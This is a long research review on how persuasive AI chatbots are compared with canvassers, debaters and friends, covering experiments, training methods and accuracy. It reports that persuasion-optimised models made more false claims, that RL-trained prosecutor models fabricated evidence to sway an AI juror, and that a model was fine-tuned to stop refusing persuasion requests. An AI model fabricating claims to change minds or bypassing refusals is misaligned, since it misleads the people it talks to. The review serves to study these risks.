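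The debaters had been coached before they tied with the slowed-down AI, so the tie doesn't show that slowing the AI would have been enough for them to catch up without coaching. There could also be a small difference between the two groups that the study didn't clearly detect. However, the exact explanation may not matter much to a campaign choosing between human texters and a chatbot, since it has no reason to slow its chatbot down.

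### Donations to Save the Children

In the fourth experiment, the persuaders asked targets to donate to Save the Children. Each target received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it. The canvassing firm's team had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023, or about £36.50 per donor. Eighteen of the firm's canvassers competed against Claude Opus 4.6, the model that had done best in the earlier experiments. The researchers told the model to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves.

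In results first published in June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the AI raised the average donation by 17.2p compared with a neutral conversation, and the canvassers by 6.4p. The 95% interval around the 10.8p gap ran from 6.4p to 15.1p. In their revised November paper, they estimate the gap at 14.7p. They describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers, but that ratio is very uncertain. In the June analysis, the canvassers' own effect could have been anywhere from zero to 12.8p, and because the ratio divides by a number that might be close to zero, it could take a very wide range of values.

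In the June figures, the share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and the AI's donors gave 12.9p more on average. The second figure is harder to interpret because it compares only donors. If the AI persuaded some reluctant people to give a few pence, for instance, they would lower the average among its donors while adding to the total.

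Targets also rated the AI higher on all 14 questions about how their partner had tried to persuade them. The biggest difference was in helping them plan when and how to give, which nobody had instructed the model to do. They also found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. But someone who has just decided to give may rate the whole conversation more favorably, so these ratings can't show which part of it produced the donation.

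The AI's advantage therefore applies to small donations as well as opinion ratings. But people were giving away at most £1 of the study's money, while the firm's usual donors gave far more, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a chatbot would beat a canvasser at asking for £10 a month.

### Ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all the targets back. People from the first two experiments had held their conversations a median of ten months earlier. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so about 15% of it remained. The researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders.

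These numbers are too small to show that AI persuasion lasts and human persuasion doesn't. If a human effect of 7 points had also shrunk to 15% of its original size, about one point would be left, which an experiment could easily miss. Both effects may have faded at a similar rate, which would have reduced an initial lead of 5 or 6 points to less than one.

In the American election experiment, about a third of the effect remained after a month. Together, the two results suggest that most of the loss comes early, but the topics and countries differed, and nobody has measured the whole decline in one group of people. The follow-up also wasn't preregistered, meaning the researchers hadn't publicly committed to a plan for it before collecting the data. They did reuse the statistical models registered for the original experiments, which left them less freedom to choose a favourable analysis.

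People from the donation experiment received another £1 a median of four and a half months after their conversation. The conversation had no detectable effect on how much of that £1 they gave. A fading effect may not matter much to a charity, which already has the first donation. But a political campaign would need to reach voters shortly before they vote, or talk to them more than once.

### What the chat format took away from the humans

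The researchers disabled copying and pasting so that human persuaders couldn't use AI-written text. They also stopped human persuaders from typing while waiting for a reply, so they had to write each message during their own turn. Both rules may have mattered a lot if the AI won by providing more information.

Outside an experiment, a person who texts voters for a living could keep a file of prepared answers. A debater with 20 well-researched paragraphs ready to paste might send as many facts as the AI does, though pasted text would fit the conversation less well than a reply written for it. Hackenburg and colleagues say the ban on pasting may have slowed people down, but they didn't test how much of the AI's lead would remain without it.

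Typing is also a slow way for a person to argue. The debaters wrote 51 words in 92 seconds, or about 33 words a minute, while people speak at roughly 150. Speaking would speed up an AI less, because the listener has to be able to follow it. If the AI's lead depends on how much information it gives, that lead should be smaller in a spoken conversation.

Meeting in person might also help humans by letting them build rapport or show who they are. In earlier field experiments, professional canvassers produced lasting changes in political attitudes through long conversations. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text, and an experiment in which skilled, non-judgmental listening didn't make video conversations more persuasive. Nobody has repeated their comparison face to face, so the AI's lead has been shown only in text.

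The format also removed part of a canvasser's job, getting people to talk at all. Tadepalli cites one campaign that used chatbots to text voters before the 2026 US midterms and reported that only 1.7% of the voters replied. There is no matching figure for human texters in that campaign, so this doesn't show that people would have gotten more replies.

### Experts at persuading strangers

All the human persuaders were strangers to the people they tried to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders whom people already know and trust.

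That warning is plausible. People have to believe a claim before it can change their minds, and they may give less weight to a stranger's claims than to those of somebody they trust. Suppose an AI gives a patient 37 facts about a new medicine, and the patient's longtime doctor gives two. The patient may give the doctor's two facts more weight than the AI's 37, particularly if the facts are hard to check. Counting claims misses this difference because it treats them all as equal, whoever makes them.

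The text format limited even the trust that strangers can earn. The targets couldn't see a face or hear a voice, and nobody told them that their partner was an experienced canvasser or a champion debater. The AI didn't have to overcome any distrust of machines. That may have made little difference, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite an experiment in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. But those messages came from an unknown source, so the experiment is weak evidence of how an AI would compare with a friend.

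Canvassers and debaters are also unusual because their work is largely persuading strangers. A family doctor, a union representative or a sister may be much worse at this, and would probably have been less persuasive than the debaters in these experiments. Their influence depends on the other person knowing them, and the researchers assigned conversation partners at random.

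## What makes a conversation with an AI persuasive?

A chatbot's persuasiveness depends less on its size than on its post-training and the instructions in its prompt. The best evidence comes from the *Levers* experiments, in which Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on British adults. The most persuasive versions tended to make more factual claims, and more of those claims were wrong. It is harder to establish whether the claims themselves changed people's minds.

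The three experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and covered 707 political issues. They produced 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, because many took part more than once. The researchers randomly assigned the model, its post-training and its persuasion strategy to estimate the effect of each separately. They also tested personalisation, which added less than half a point.

### Conversations and written messages

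In two of the experiments, some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o's message moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points further. With GPT-4.5, the message moved them by 6.9 points and a conversation added 3.6. Conversations were therefore about half as persuasive again as messages. (The paper puts GPT-4o's advantage at 41%, but its own figures work out at 48%.)

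This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interaction. A 200-word message takes about a minute to read, while the average conversation lasted nine minutes and gave the model several chances to add arguments and answer objections. A fairer test would compare a conversation with a written argument of the same length.

A month later, most of the conversation's advantage over the message had gone. Among people who answered the questions again, the effect of talking to GPT-4o had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2 (36% of the original effect), and the effect of reading its message had fallen from 6.1 to 3.0 (50%). In a second set of GPT-4o conversations, on a wider range of issues, 42% of the effect remained. The remaining difference between talking and reading was 0.2 points, with a margin of error of nearly 2 points either way, so some advantage may have survived. But a campaign that wants to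 change opinions for a month may do nearly as well with a short message, which takes much less of the reader's time.

In an American study, conversation had no clear advantage even on the day. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 people and another with 1,819 on teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing view in one of four ways:

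- a generic message
- a message tailored to the person's background and politics
- a six-turn conversation that argued directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the model asked questions to help people find their own reasons to change

Most effects were between 2.5 and 4 points, and neither conversation nor tailoring reliably beat the generic message. The motivational interview was often the weakest and had no clear effect on views about immigration.

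These results conflict less than they seem to. If a conversation is 50% more persuasive than a message, an effect of 2.5 to 4 points would grow by 1.2 to 2 points. Argyle and colleagues estimate they could reliably detect differences above about 1.5 points, so they could have missed an advantage of this size.

Their conversations also added less to the messages. To isolate the effect of engaging with an argument, the researchers checked that the core arguments were similar across conditions. If conversation persuades mainly by giving people more information, that design should shrink its advantage. The motivational interview fits this explanation, because the researchers told the model not to introduce new arguments. Participants also spent a few minutes at most on these conversations, compared with nine minutes in Britain.

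### Larger models

The researchers measured each model's scale by its compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in its initial training. Across 17 models, each tenfold increase in compute was associated with a 1.6-point increase in persuasive effect (95% interval 1.1 to 2.1). By this estimate, a model trained with 100 times as much compute as another would be about 3.2 points more persuasive.

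Larger models often have better post-training too, which could explain part of the rise. To separate the effects of size and post-training, the researchers gave the same post-training, on 100,000 ordinary conversations, to models that anyone can download and modify. The slope among these models was similar, at 1.8 points. The smallest moved opinions by 1.2 points and the largest, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, by 8.7.

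Most of that gain came at the small end of the range. Qwen1.5-32B, a mid-sized model, reached 7.4 points with about a fiftieth of the large Llama's compute. A curve fitted these models' results slightly better than a straight line, but not by enough for the researchers to prefer it. The straight line may therefore overestimate the gain from further scaling.

Among commercial models, scale had no reliable relationship with persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), even though those models used roughly 5 and 12 times as much compute, respectively, by outside estimates. The March version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, which probably had the same scale. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.6 points, gaining 3.5 points through scale alone would take about 160 times as much compute.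 OpenAI's post-training most likely made the difference, but outsiders don't know what the company changed.

### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically for persuasion. One method was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, in this case about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added only 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

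A reward model worked better. The procedure had four steps:

1. Collect 56,283 conversations in which people gave their opinions before and after talking to GPT-4o.
2. Train a second model to read a conversation up to any point and predict how persuasive it will turn out to be.
3. In each new conversation, generate at least 12 possible replies at every turn.
4. Score the replies with the reward model and send only the one with the highest score.

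Suppose someone says that rent caps would make landlords sell their properties. One candidate reply might cite evidence from another city, another might tell a tenant's story, and a third might ask a question. If the reward model predicts final support of 58, 61 and 64, respectively, the person sees only the third reply.

The benefit depends on how much the candidates differ. If their effects follow a bell curve, the expected gain from one choice is roughly:

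gain = *r* × *s* × *c*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the candidate replies' true effects, *r* is the correlation between predicted and true effects, and *c* depends on the number of candidates. Since *c* is 1.63 for 12 candidates and 1.87 for 20, generating more candidates soon adds little. If all the replies are nearly the same, *s* is close to zero, and picking the best one gains little even with a perfect reward model.

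This may explain why the method added 2.3 points to the Llama models but only 0.6 to commercial ones, whose replies may vary less. The researchers also had the reward model choose only among replies that used the same strategy. Letting it choose between strategies might have increased the gain.

The most striking result was for a small Llama model that can run on a laptop, whose effect rose from 5.9 points to 9.0, about the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with little computing power could use this method to get around large companies' safeguards. However, the reward model was a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, so the whole system wouldn't have fitted on a laptop. Someone avoiding OpenAI would need to collect enough conversations and train a different reward model on them.

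*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) had the opposite result for imitation. The researchers first trained a small Llama model on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing requests to persuade. They then trained it to imitate persuasive arguments, and finally used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of arguments to favour the one that moved people more. Among 835 Americans who read texts about ten political issues, imitation raised the average attitude change from 0.10 to 0.18 on the study's scale, while preference optimisation added less than 0.01.

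The starting points may explain the difference. A model that had just been trained on text from conspiracy websites probably had more to learn from good arguments than the British models, which had already been trained to hold ordinary conversations. Preference optimisation also changes a model once, here using pairs from the same data as the imitation stage, whereas a reward model can respond to what the person has just said. But the study is weak evidence against reward models, because it wasn't preregistered and its GPT-4 texts were no more persuasive than neutral ones, which is hard to reconcile with the British results.

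Developers can also use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different replies and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. This takes many conversations, so researchers often use other language models as targets. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) rewarded the persuader after every turn rather than only at the end, making it easier to identify which replies helped. Their model won full acceptance from simulated targets 52.5% of the time, compared with 25.8% for the best off-the-shelf model.

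We can't assume the same gain with people. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports that language models simply told to play the person being persuaded don't reproduce how people's beliefs change during a conversation. Liu and Shen's simulation is more elaborate, but a persuader trained on it could still learn tactics that only work on simulated people.

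### Eight persuasion strategies

The *Levers* experiments randomly gave models one of eight prompts. One of these, the plain prompt, told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, and the table compares the others with it. The last two columns come from the third experiment, which used only commercial models.

| Strategy | Difference from plain prompt, all experiments (points) | Difference from plain prompt, third experiment (points) | Claims per conversation, third experiment |
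|---|---|---|---|
| Information: give facts and evidence | +2.3 | +2.8 | 21.8 |
| Mixture: use any of the strategies | +1.4 | +1.9 | 12.4 |
| Debate: use techniques from parliamentary debates | +1.3 | +1.2 | 12.8 |
| Norms: show that other people agree | 0.0 | −0.9 | 12.0 |
| Storytelling: use personal experiences and narratives | 0.0 | −0.8 | 6.9 |
| Plain prompt | – | – | 4.3 |
| Moral reframing: appeal to the target's values | −0.8 | −1.8 | 2.1 |
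| Deep canvassing: ask for the target's views and listen before arguing | −1.5 | −3.5 | 2.4 |

The information prompt, which asked the AI for facts, moved opinions by 10.6 points on average, 27% more than the plain prompt's 8.3. This ranking did not hold in the petition experiment, where prompting for facts increased signatures the least.

Deep canvassing comes from face-to-face campaigning and may work poorly in a short text chat, because a model that uses several of its seven turns to listen has few left to argue. People may also care less about being heard by a machine than by a person. Hackenburg and colleagues stress that their results show only how well AI models carried out these strategies, and that humans might use them more effectively.

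### Information density

Information density is the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation, whether true or false. "Rents rose by 8% last year" counts, but "everyone deserves a decent home" doesn't. The researchers used GPT-4o to find 466,769 claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Two professional fact-checkers also counted the claims in 198 messages, and their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87.

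Strategies that produced more claims were generally more persuasive. The correlation was 0.77, though with only eight strategies its 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. Each extra claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points (0.23 to 0.38), so a prompt that produced ten more claims should add about 3 points. Across all combinations of model, training and prompt, information density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion, and 75% among commercial models.

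These figures don't prove that an extra claim causes an extra 0.30 points. The researchers randomly assigned the prompts, but each prompt changed more than the number of claims. A model told to give evidence may also write longer replies, sound more serious or stay closer to the subject. The same problem affects the experiment with the slowed-down AI.

The number of claims alone doesn't explain several results in the third experiment. The norms prompt produced nearly three times as many claims as the plain prompt but was less persuasive. Switching from deep canvassing to the plain prompt added two claims and increased persuasion by 3.5 points, while switching from the plain prompt to the information prompt added more than 17 claims but increased persuasion by 2.8 points.

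Differences between models raise the same doubt. When prompted for information, Grok-3 made 35 claims per conversation and moved opinions by 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5 made 22 and moved them by 15.5. Participants also rated GPT-4.5 as slightly more informative. Across strategies, these ratings correlated with persuasion at 0.90, at least as strongly as the number of claims did. People may respond to what they feel they have learned rather than to how much the model writes, although being persuaded could also make a conversation seem more informative.

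### Why more claims might help

Each claim might change an opinion slightly. Someone might favour rent caps a little more after hearing a fact about evictions, and a little more again after one about wages. If the facts are equally strong and don't overlap, the total effect should rise in proportion to their number.

Another possibility is that most claims do nothing, but a longer list is more likely to include one that matters to the person. If each claim has an independent probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that at least one of *n* claims does is:

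1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each claim had a 5% chance of persuading someone, six claims would persuade 26% of people and 22 claims would persuade 68%. Doubling the number of claims from 22 to 44 would raise the figure to only 90%, so each extra claim would add less.

The number of claims might also persuade people. Someone who can't check 20 claims about housing may conclude that anyone with so much evidence is probably right, and could then change their mind without remembering any of them.

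The evidence doesn't settle the question. In the third experiment, the information prompt produced a small gain per claim, which is evidence against every claim having the same effect. Grok's results are evidence against the idea that making many claims is enough. If persuasion depended on finding the one argument that suited each person, telling the model about that person's views might have helped more than it did. But people may not know in advance which argument would change their mind, so their stated reasons might be little help in finding it.

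A better experiment would keep the length and speed of the AI's messages constant while randomly varying how many claims they contained and how relevant those claims were. Replacing relevant facts with equally impressive but irrelevant ones should make the messages less persuasive if the facts themselves matter, but should make little difference if volume alone persuades.

Asking for people's opinions after every message would help show whether a conversation persuades them through small steps or a single decisive claim. Most people's opinions would move gradually if small steps were responsible, but would jump, at different points for different people, if one claim were decisive. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* introduces a tool for collecting these turn-by-turn opinions and finds two clusters in how they change. Researchers using it would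 still need to vary the claims at random. An easier first step could be to analyze existing data from the *Levers* experiments, in which participants explained in their own words why their opinions had changed.

### Persuasion and accuracy

The researchers used a version of GPT-4o with web search to score each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Claims averaged 77, and 81% scored above 50, the threshold for counting as accurate.

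Accuracy fell when models tried to provide more information. The table shows the share of claims that counted as accurate in the third experiment.

| Model | Other prompts | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 90% | 84% |
| GPT-4.5 | 82% | 72% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 78% | 62% |
| Grok-3 | 73% | 45% |

A model asked for many specific facts may run out of well-established ones and start offering doubtful ones. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the information prompt raised the number of accurate claims per conversation from about 7 to 17 and inaccurate claims from about 2 to 11. Participants would have had no easy way to tell which claims were accurate.

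Training sometimes reduced accuracy too. The reward model made the Llama models more persuasive but reduced their share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The more persuasive version of GPT-4o was also about 12.5 points less accurate than the older one. But among models with identical post-training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Supervised fine-tuning also improved accuracy by 4.9 points without reducing persuasion.

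False claims could help a model persuade, or they could be a side effect of making so many claims. To test this, the researchers told the large Llama model to use fabricated information. It was 0.7 points less persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt, a difference that could be due to chance. But this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The researchers also found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims.

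Reinforcement learning can lead a model to make false claims without anyone telling it to lie. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small models to act as prosecutors in historical cases from London's Old Bailey court. Another language model played the juror, and the only substantial reward came from raising the juror's belief in the defendant's guilt. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, which made invented evidence easier to spot.

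When a juror started at a 10% probability of guilt, training increased the average shift from 37–49 percentage points to 86, out of a possible 90. Fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The models also became worse at recognising their own fabrications, so some of these claims may have been mistakes rather than lies.

It is unclear whether the same tactics would work as well on people. Trained models used lines such as "I urge you to update your belief", which may work better on a language model reporting a probability than on a human juror. The fabrication is still worrying, because rewarding a model only for changing minds doesn't favor true evidence over false. Wei and colleagues got the best balance by combining guidance on acceptable strategies, a few honest examples and a penalty for misconduct. Teaching models to detect fabrications wasn't always enough.

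### The most persuasive combination

To estimate how persuasive an AI could be with the best settings, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the effect of each combination of AI model, prompt, training and personalisation. They used it to select the 500 conversations with the highest predicted effects, then measured how persuasive those conversations had been. They made each prediction from data that excluded that conversation, so its own result couldn't influence whether it was selected.

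These conversations moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 across all conversations. Among people who had initially disagreed, the effect was 26.1 points, compared with 15.2.

Most of this gain required only a good model and a simple instruction. In the third experiment, GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o each moved opinions by about 15.5 points with the information prompt. Those averages include conversations in which a reward model selected the replies, but across all prompts the reward model added only 1.0 to 1.3 points to the two models' effects. The 500 conversations averaged 22.5 claims each, and 30% of those claims were inaccurate. That is almost seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average conversation.

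## Are friends and family more persuasive than strangers?

People influence whether others in their household vote. In two sets of experiments, between 30% and 60% of the effect of a reminder to vote passed from the person who received it to others in their home, although the lower figure is uncertain. It is harder to tell whether friends and relatives are better than strangers at changing opinions, because the strongest experiments on close ties measured people's behavior rather than their opinions.

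### Strangers campaigning for a candidate

A visit from a campaign worker rarely changes how someone votes in a general election. Kalla and Broockman (2017) analysed 49 American field experiments, nine of them their own, in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*. Phone calls and visits in the two months before an election moved vote choice by an average of 0.58 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.50 to 1.66.

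In Ohio, visits in late August and early September 2016 raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by about 6 points, but the effect had disappeared by election day, and visits closer to the election had no clear effect. Kalla and Broockman argue that by then voters have heard most of what a campaign could tell them, and nearly everyone chooses by party label.

Strangers are more persuasive when there are no party labels. On ballot measures, campaign contact moved votes by 3.2 points on average. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary, the organisation that did the Ohio canvassing raised support for its candidate by about 11 points, measured a week later.

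Chatbots also had a much smaller effect in the 2024 presidential race, where each candidate's chatbot moved preferences by about 1.4 points, than on a Massachusetts ballot question. That presidential effect is within the interval for human contact, and the researchers measured it minutes after the conversation instead of days or weeks later. An AI may well beat canvassers in a text chat about pensions, but these figures don't show that it would beat a doorstep visit in a presidential race.

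Campaigns have small effects on turnout too. Enos and Fowler (2015) cite an analysis of more than 200 experiments, in which canvassing raised turnout by an average of 1.0 percentage points, direct mail by 0.7 and phone calls by 0.4.

### Lasting change from one visit

Strangers have had longer-lasting effects when they talked about prejudice using deep canvassing, the approach that worked worst for AI models in the *Levers* experiments. Broockman and Kalla (2016) tested it in South Florida, where 56 canvassers visited voters to talk about transgender people. The canvassers asked each voter to describe a time when others had judged them for being different, then encouraged them to see a parallel with transgender people's lives. For comparison, other voters had a conversation about recycling.

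The conversations lasted around ten minutes and made voters about 10 points warmer towards transgender people on a "feeling thermometer". For comparison, Americans' warmth towards gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. Voters who had the conversation were still more accepting three months later. But only 501 people took part, and later experiments found smaller effects.

*Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reports three of these, with 6,869 voters in total. In the experiment on unauthorised immigrants, canvassers gave some voters only arguments. With others, they used the same arguments but also exchanged personal stories and listened without judging. The arguments alone had no detectable effect. The fuller conversation improved attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, which would be 2.4 points on a scale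 with a standard deviation of 30. This average includes people who opened the door but didn't finish the conversation, so the effect on those who finished was probably larger.

Arguments failed here even though giving facts was the best strategy for chatbots. The canvassers' shorter conversations averaged five minutes, probably too little time for the dozens of claims a chatbot can make. Attitudes towards immigrants may also depend less on facts than views about the pension age do. Or the arguments may have worked, but their effect wore off before the first follow-up survey, which began four days after the visit.

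That delay also makes it harder to compare how long the effects last, because the canvassing surveys would have missed any drop in the first few days. The fuller conversation moved views on immigration policy by 0.11 standard deviations after a week, 0.06 after a month and 0.08 after three to six months, with no clear sign of fading. In the British experiments, most of the AI's effect had disappeared after ten months. But after several months, the remaining effect was roughly 2 points for both methods.

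### Why agreement between friends proves little

*Yahtzee*, a paper that matched Facebook users to voting records, notes that friends, relatives and co-workers tend to resemble each other in whether they vote. They may influence one another, but people also choose friends who are like them, and friends often live in the same places and hear the same news. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) point out in *Social influence and political mobilization* that all three processes produce similar patterns in the data.

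Suppose 1,000 people each name their best friend. Half of the 1,000 support a rent cap, and none of them has discussed it with their friend. Because people tend to befriend others with similar politics, 80% of the pairs still agree.

| | Friend supports the cap | Friend opposes the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 500 supporters | 400 | 100 |
| 500 opponents | 100 | 400 |

Among supporters of the cap, 80% have a friend who also supports it, compared with 20% of opponents. A survey would find this 60-point gap even though nobody had influenced anybody.

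Shared surroundings can create a gap even if people choose their friends at random. Imagine two towns of equal size where everyone's friends live in their own town. Rents have soared in the first, where 70% support the cap, and stayed low in the second, where 30% do. A supporter has a 70% chance of living in the first town, so their friend has a 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, chance of also supporting the cap. For an opponent's friend, the chance is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. The gap is 16 points, again without friends influencing each other.

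To measure influence, researchers need to change the views of one friend, chosen at random, and see whether the other friend's views change too. Suppose a canvasser visits one person in each of many randomly chosen pairs of friends and raises support among the people visited from 50% to 60%. Support among their friends, whom the canvasser never meets, rises from 50% to 52%. For every ten people the canvasser persuades, two friends also change their minds, compared with the six we would expect if the 60-point gap were all due to influence.

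### Voters who share a home

Nickerson (2008), in *Is Voting Contagious?*, tested whether encouragement to vote spreads between two voters who live together. Canvassers visited homes with two registered voters and either encouraged whoever answered the door to vote or talked to them about recycling. Nickerson then compared turnout among the people who had not come to the door. In each of two experiments, about 60% of the effect on the person who answered passed to the other voter.

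Wikisum, an archive of graduate students' notes, puts the effects in the 2002 congressional primaries in Denver and Minneapolis at 9.8 points for the person at the door and 6.0 for the other voter. The archive's owner doesn't vouch for the notes, but the second effect is about 61% of the first, which is consistent with Nickerson's 60%.

The other voter may have overheard the canvasser, so some of the 6 points may have come directly from a stranger. Bhatti, Dahlgaard and colleagues reduced this problem in *How Voter Mobilization from Short Text Messages Travels within Households and Families* (2017) by texting young Danes before two elections, because other people are less likely to see a text than to overhear a canvasser. They estimate that about 30% of the texts' effect passed to others in the household, including parents, but the effect was small to begin with, so they couldn't be certain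 that any of it had spread.

Parents who lived elsewhere showed no sign of an effect. If that is right, sharing a home matters more for turnout than being related, perhaps for practical reasons. A son who says he is leaving to vote makes it easy for his mother to come along, without having to change her mind about anything. In a survey of more than 4,000 Danish voters, about 60% had gone to the polling station with someone else. Of these, 81% went with a relative they lived with and only 5% with a relative who lived elsewhere.

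### Close friends on Facebook

Facebook let researchers study friends who lived apart. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, millions of users saw a message that encouraged them to vote and showed friends who said they had voted. Bond et al. (2012), in *A 61 million person experiment in social influence*, checked public records to see who actually voted.

A person's chance of voting rose by 0.224 percentage points for each close friend who saw the message, according to National Geographic's *A 61 million person experiment on Facebook*. Close friends were the 20% of friends a person interacted with most. Other friends made people more likely to click an "I Voted" button but had no detectable effect on whether they voted.

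Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election, using voting records for 15 million people. Being assigned to see the messages raised turnout by 0.24 points (interval 0.03 to 0.44). Each close friend assigned to see a banner at the top of the page added about 0.10 points. The researchers defined close friends more strictly this time, so people had about five each.

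An effect of 0.10 points per friend adds up to 0.5 points across five friends, about twice the direct effect. Jones and colleagues estimate that the messages brought 90,000 extra people to the polls directly and another 180,000 through their friends. But a single friend's exposure had less than half the effect of a person's own. The total was large because people have several close friends, so it doesn't show that any one friend was especially persuasive. The friends may not have tried to persuade anyone, and might have just mentioned the election or offered someone a lift.

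### A text from a friend

In *Assessing the Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting on Turnout*, Schein, Vafa and colleagues (2021) studied about 5,000 people who used an app called Outvote to text voting reminders to friends before the 2018 US midterms. Users chose the friends from their phone contacts, and the app skipped a random 5% of the people in each queue of five or more. From this, the researchers estimate that a friend's text raised turnout by 8.3 percentage points, with an interval from 1.2 to 15.3.

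The calculation needs an extra step because the skipping only partly controlled who got a text. Many users stopped before the end of their queue, so only 29% of the people the app didn't skip received one. Among those it did skip, 13% received one anyway, for instance because a user added them to a new queue. The researchers therefore used a standard correction:

effect of a text = difference in turnout / difference in the share who got a text

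Here the two groups differed by 16 percentage points in the share who got a text. If they differed by 1 point in turnout, a text would have raised turnout by 1 / 0.16, or about 6 points. Dividing by 0.16 also magnifies chance errors. To reduce them, Schein and colleagues limited their main analysis to people near the front of the queues whose voting records they could match reliably, but the interval is still wide.

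An effect of 8.3 points would be many times larger than the effect of an impersonal mass text, which is usually below 1 point. About 98% of the friends' messages were the app's default text or a minor variation on it, so their wording can't explain much of the difference, and who sent the message probably mattered more.

However, users chose whom to text and may have picked friends who were likely to respond. The low end of the interval is also close to the average effect of a stranger's visit. A better test would randomly assign similar people to receive the same message from either a friend or a stranger.

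### Randomly assigned roommates

Some universities assign roommates at random, so students can't choose people like themselves. *Understanding the role of depressive symptoms in academic outcomes* describes a study of first-year students who hadn't known their roommates beforehand. Binge drinking spread between roommates, and more so between those who considered themselves best friends than between those who weren't friends.

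This seems to show that closeness increases influence, but only the room assignments were random. Students chose whether to become friends with their roommates, and a shared taste for drinking may have helped some of them do so. Roommates also share the same surroundings, such as a nearby bar. *An Assessment of Health Behavior Peer Effects in Peking University Dormitories* tries to account for this by adjusting for students' buildings and location on campus. We can't assume that political views spread in the same way, since students often drink together but may not discuss politics with their roommates.

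### Which of these advantages could an AI have?

Close friends and relatives could be influential for several reasons, and these experiments don't separate them.

The simplest difference is time. Someone who lives with you has many chances to bring up a subject and can wait for a good moment. An AI that a person uses every day could have as many chances, although repeated contact may not add much if each conversation makes the same points. An AI can't walk to the polling station with anyone, but it could help them plan the trip, and help with planning was one of the more effective ways of getting people to sign petitions.

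People may also trust a friend's advice more, or be more willing to read a friend's message. An AI might earn some of this trust by being useful and accurate over a long period. But a good impression alone may not make someone more persuasive. In *Listen for a change?*, professional canvassers had ten-minute video conversations about unauthorised immigration with 1,485 Americans. The researchers randomly varied whether the canvasser told a persuasive story and whether they listened attentively and without judgement. Good listening improved people's opinion of the canvasser, but the story was just as persuasive without it. Trust built up over years could still work differently from a good impression made in ten minutes.

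Disagreeing with someone close can also have social consequences. If you stay at home on election day, your partner will notice and may be disappointed. Bhatti and colleagues cite experiments in which turnout rose when people were told that their neighbours would find out whether they had voted. An AI can exert much less social pressure, because a user can close the conversation without anyone else knowing. Some users might still feel bad about letting down an AI companion they had grown attached to.

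Friends often share an identity as well, such as a religion, a profession or a political party. A nurse may take criticism of the health service more seriously from another nurse. An AI can write like a nurse, but a user who knows it is an AI knows it has never worked as one. We don't know how much this matters. In the deep-canvassing experiments, transgender and non-transgender canvassers both reduced prejudice, and it made little difference whether those discussing immigration were immigrants. But that research compared canvassers by whether they belonged to the group under discussion, not by whether they shared an identity with the voter.

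Of a friend's advantages, knowledge of the person is the one an AI could most easily match. A friend may know that you missed the last election because you were working late, and suggest voting early this time. An AI could learn the same thing from past conversations or a calendar. The Outvote users hardly used such knowledge in their messages, though it may have helped them decide whom to text. Their results suggest that a friend can influence someone even when the message is barely tailored.

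### Turnout is different from opinion

We can't directly compare the 8.3 points from a friend's text with the 9.4 points from a chatbot in the *Levers* experiments, because the first is an increase in voter turnout and the second is an average shift on an opinion scale. Someone who already wants to vote may need only a reminder, whereas changing an opinion usually means overcoming some disagreement.

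The petition experiments, in which signing rose by 12.8 and 19.7 points, are the closest match from the AI research. But people signed on the next page, minutes after talking to the AI. Many of Outvote's users texted their friends days or weeks before the election, and those friends then had to remember to vote and often leave the house to do it.

The turnout experiments also don't show how well friends argue. Close friends often agree about politics already, which leaves them fewer opinions to change. A sister might get you to the polling station at every election without ever changing your vote, because you already supported the same party.

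## Does an AI's influence grow over repeated conversations?

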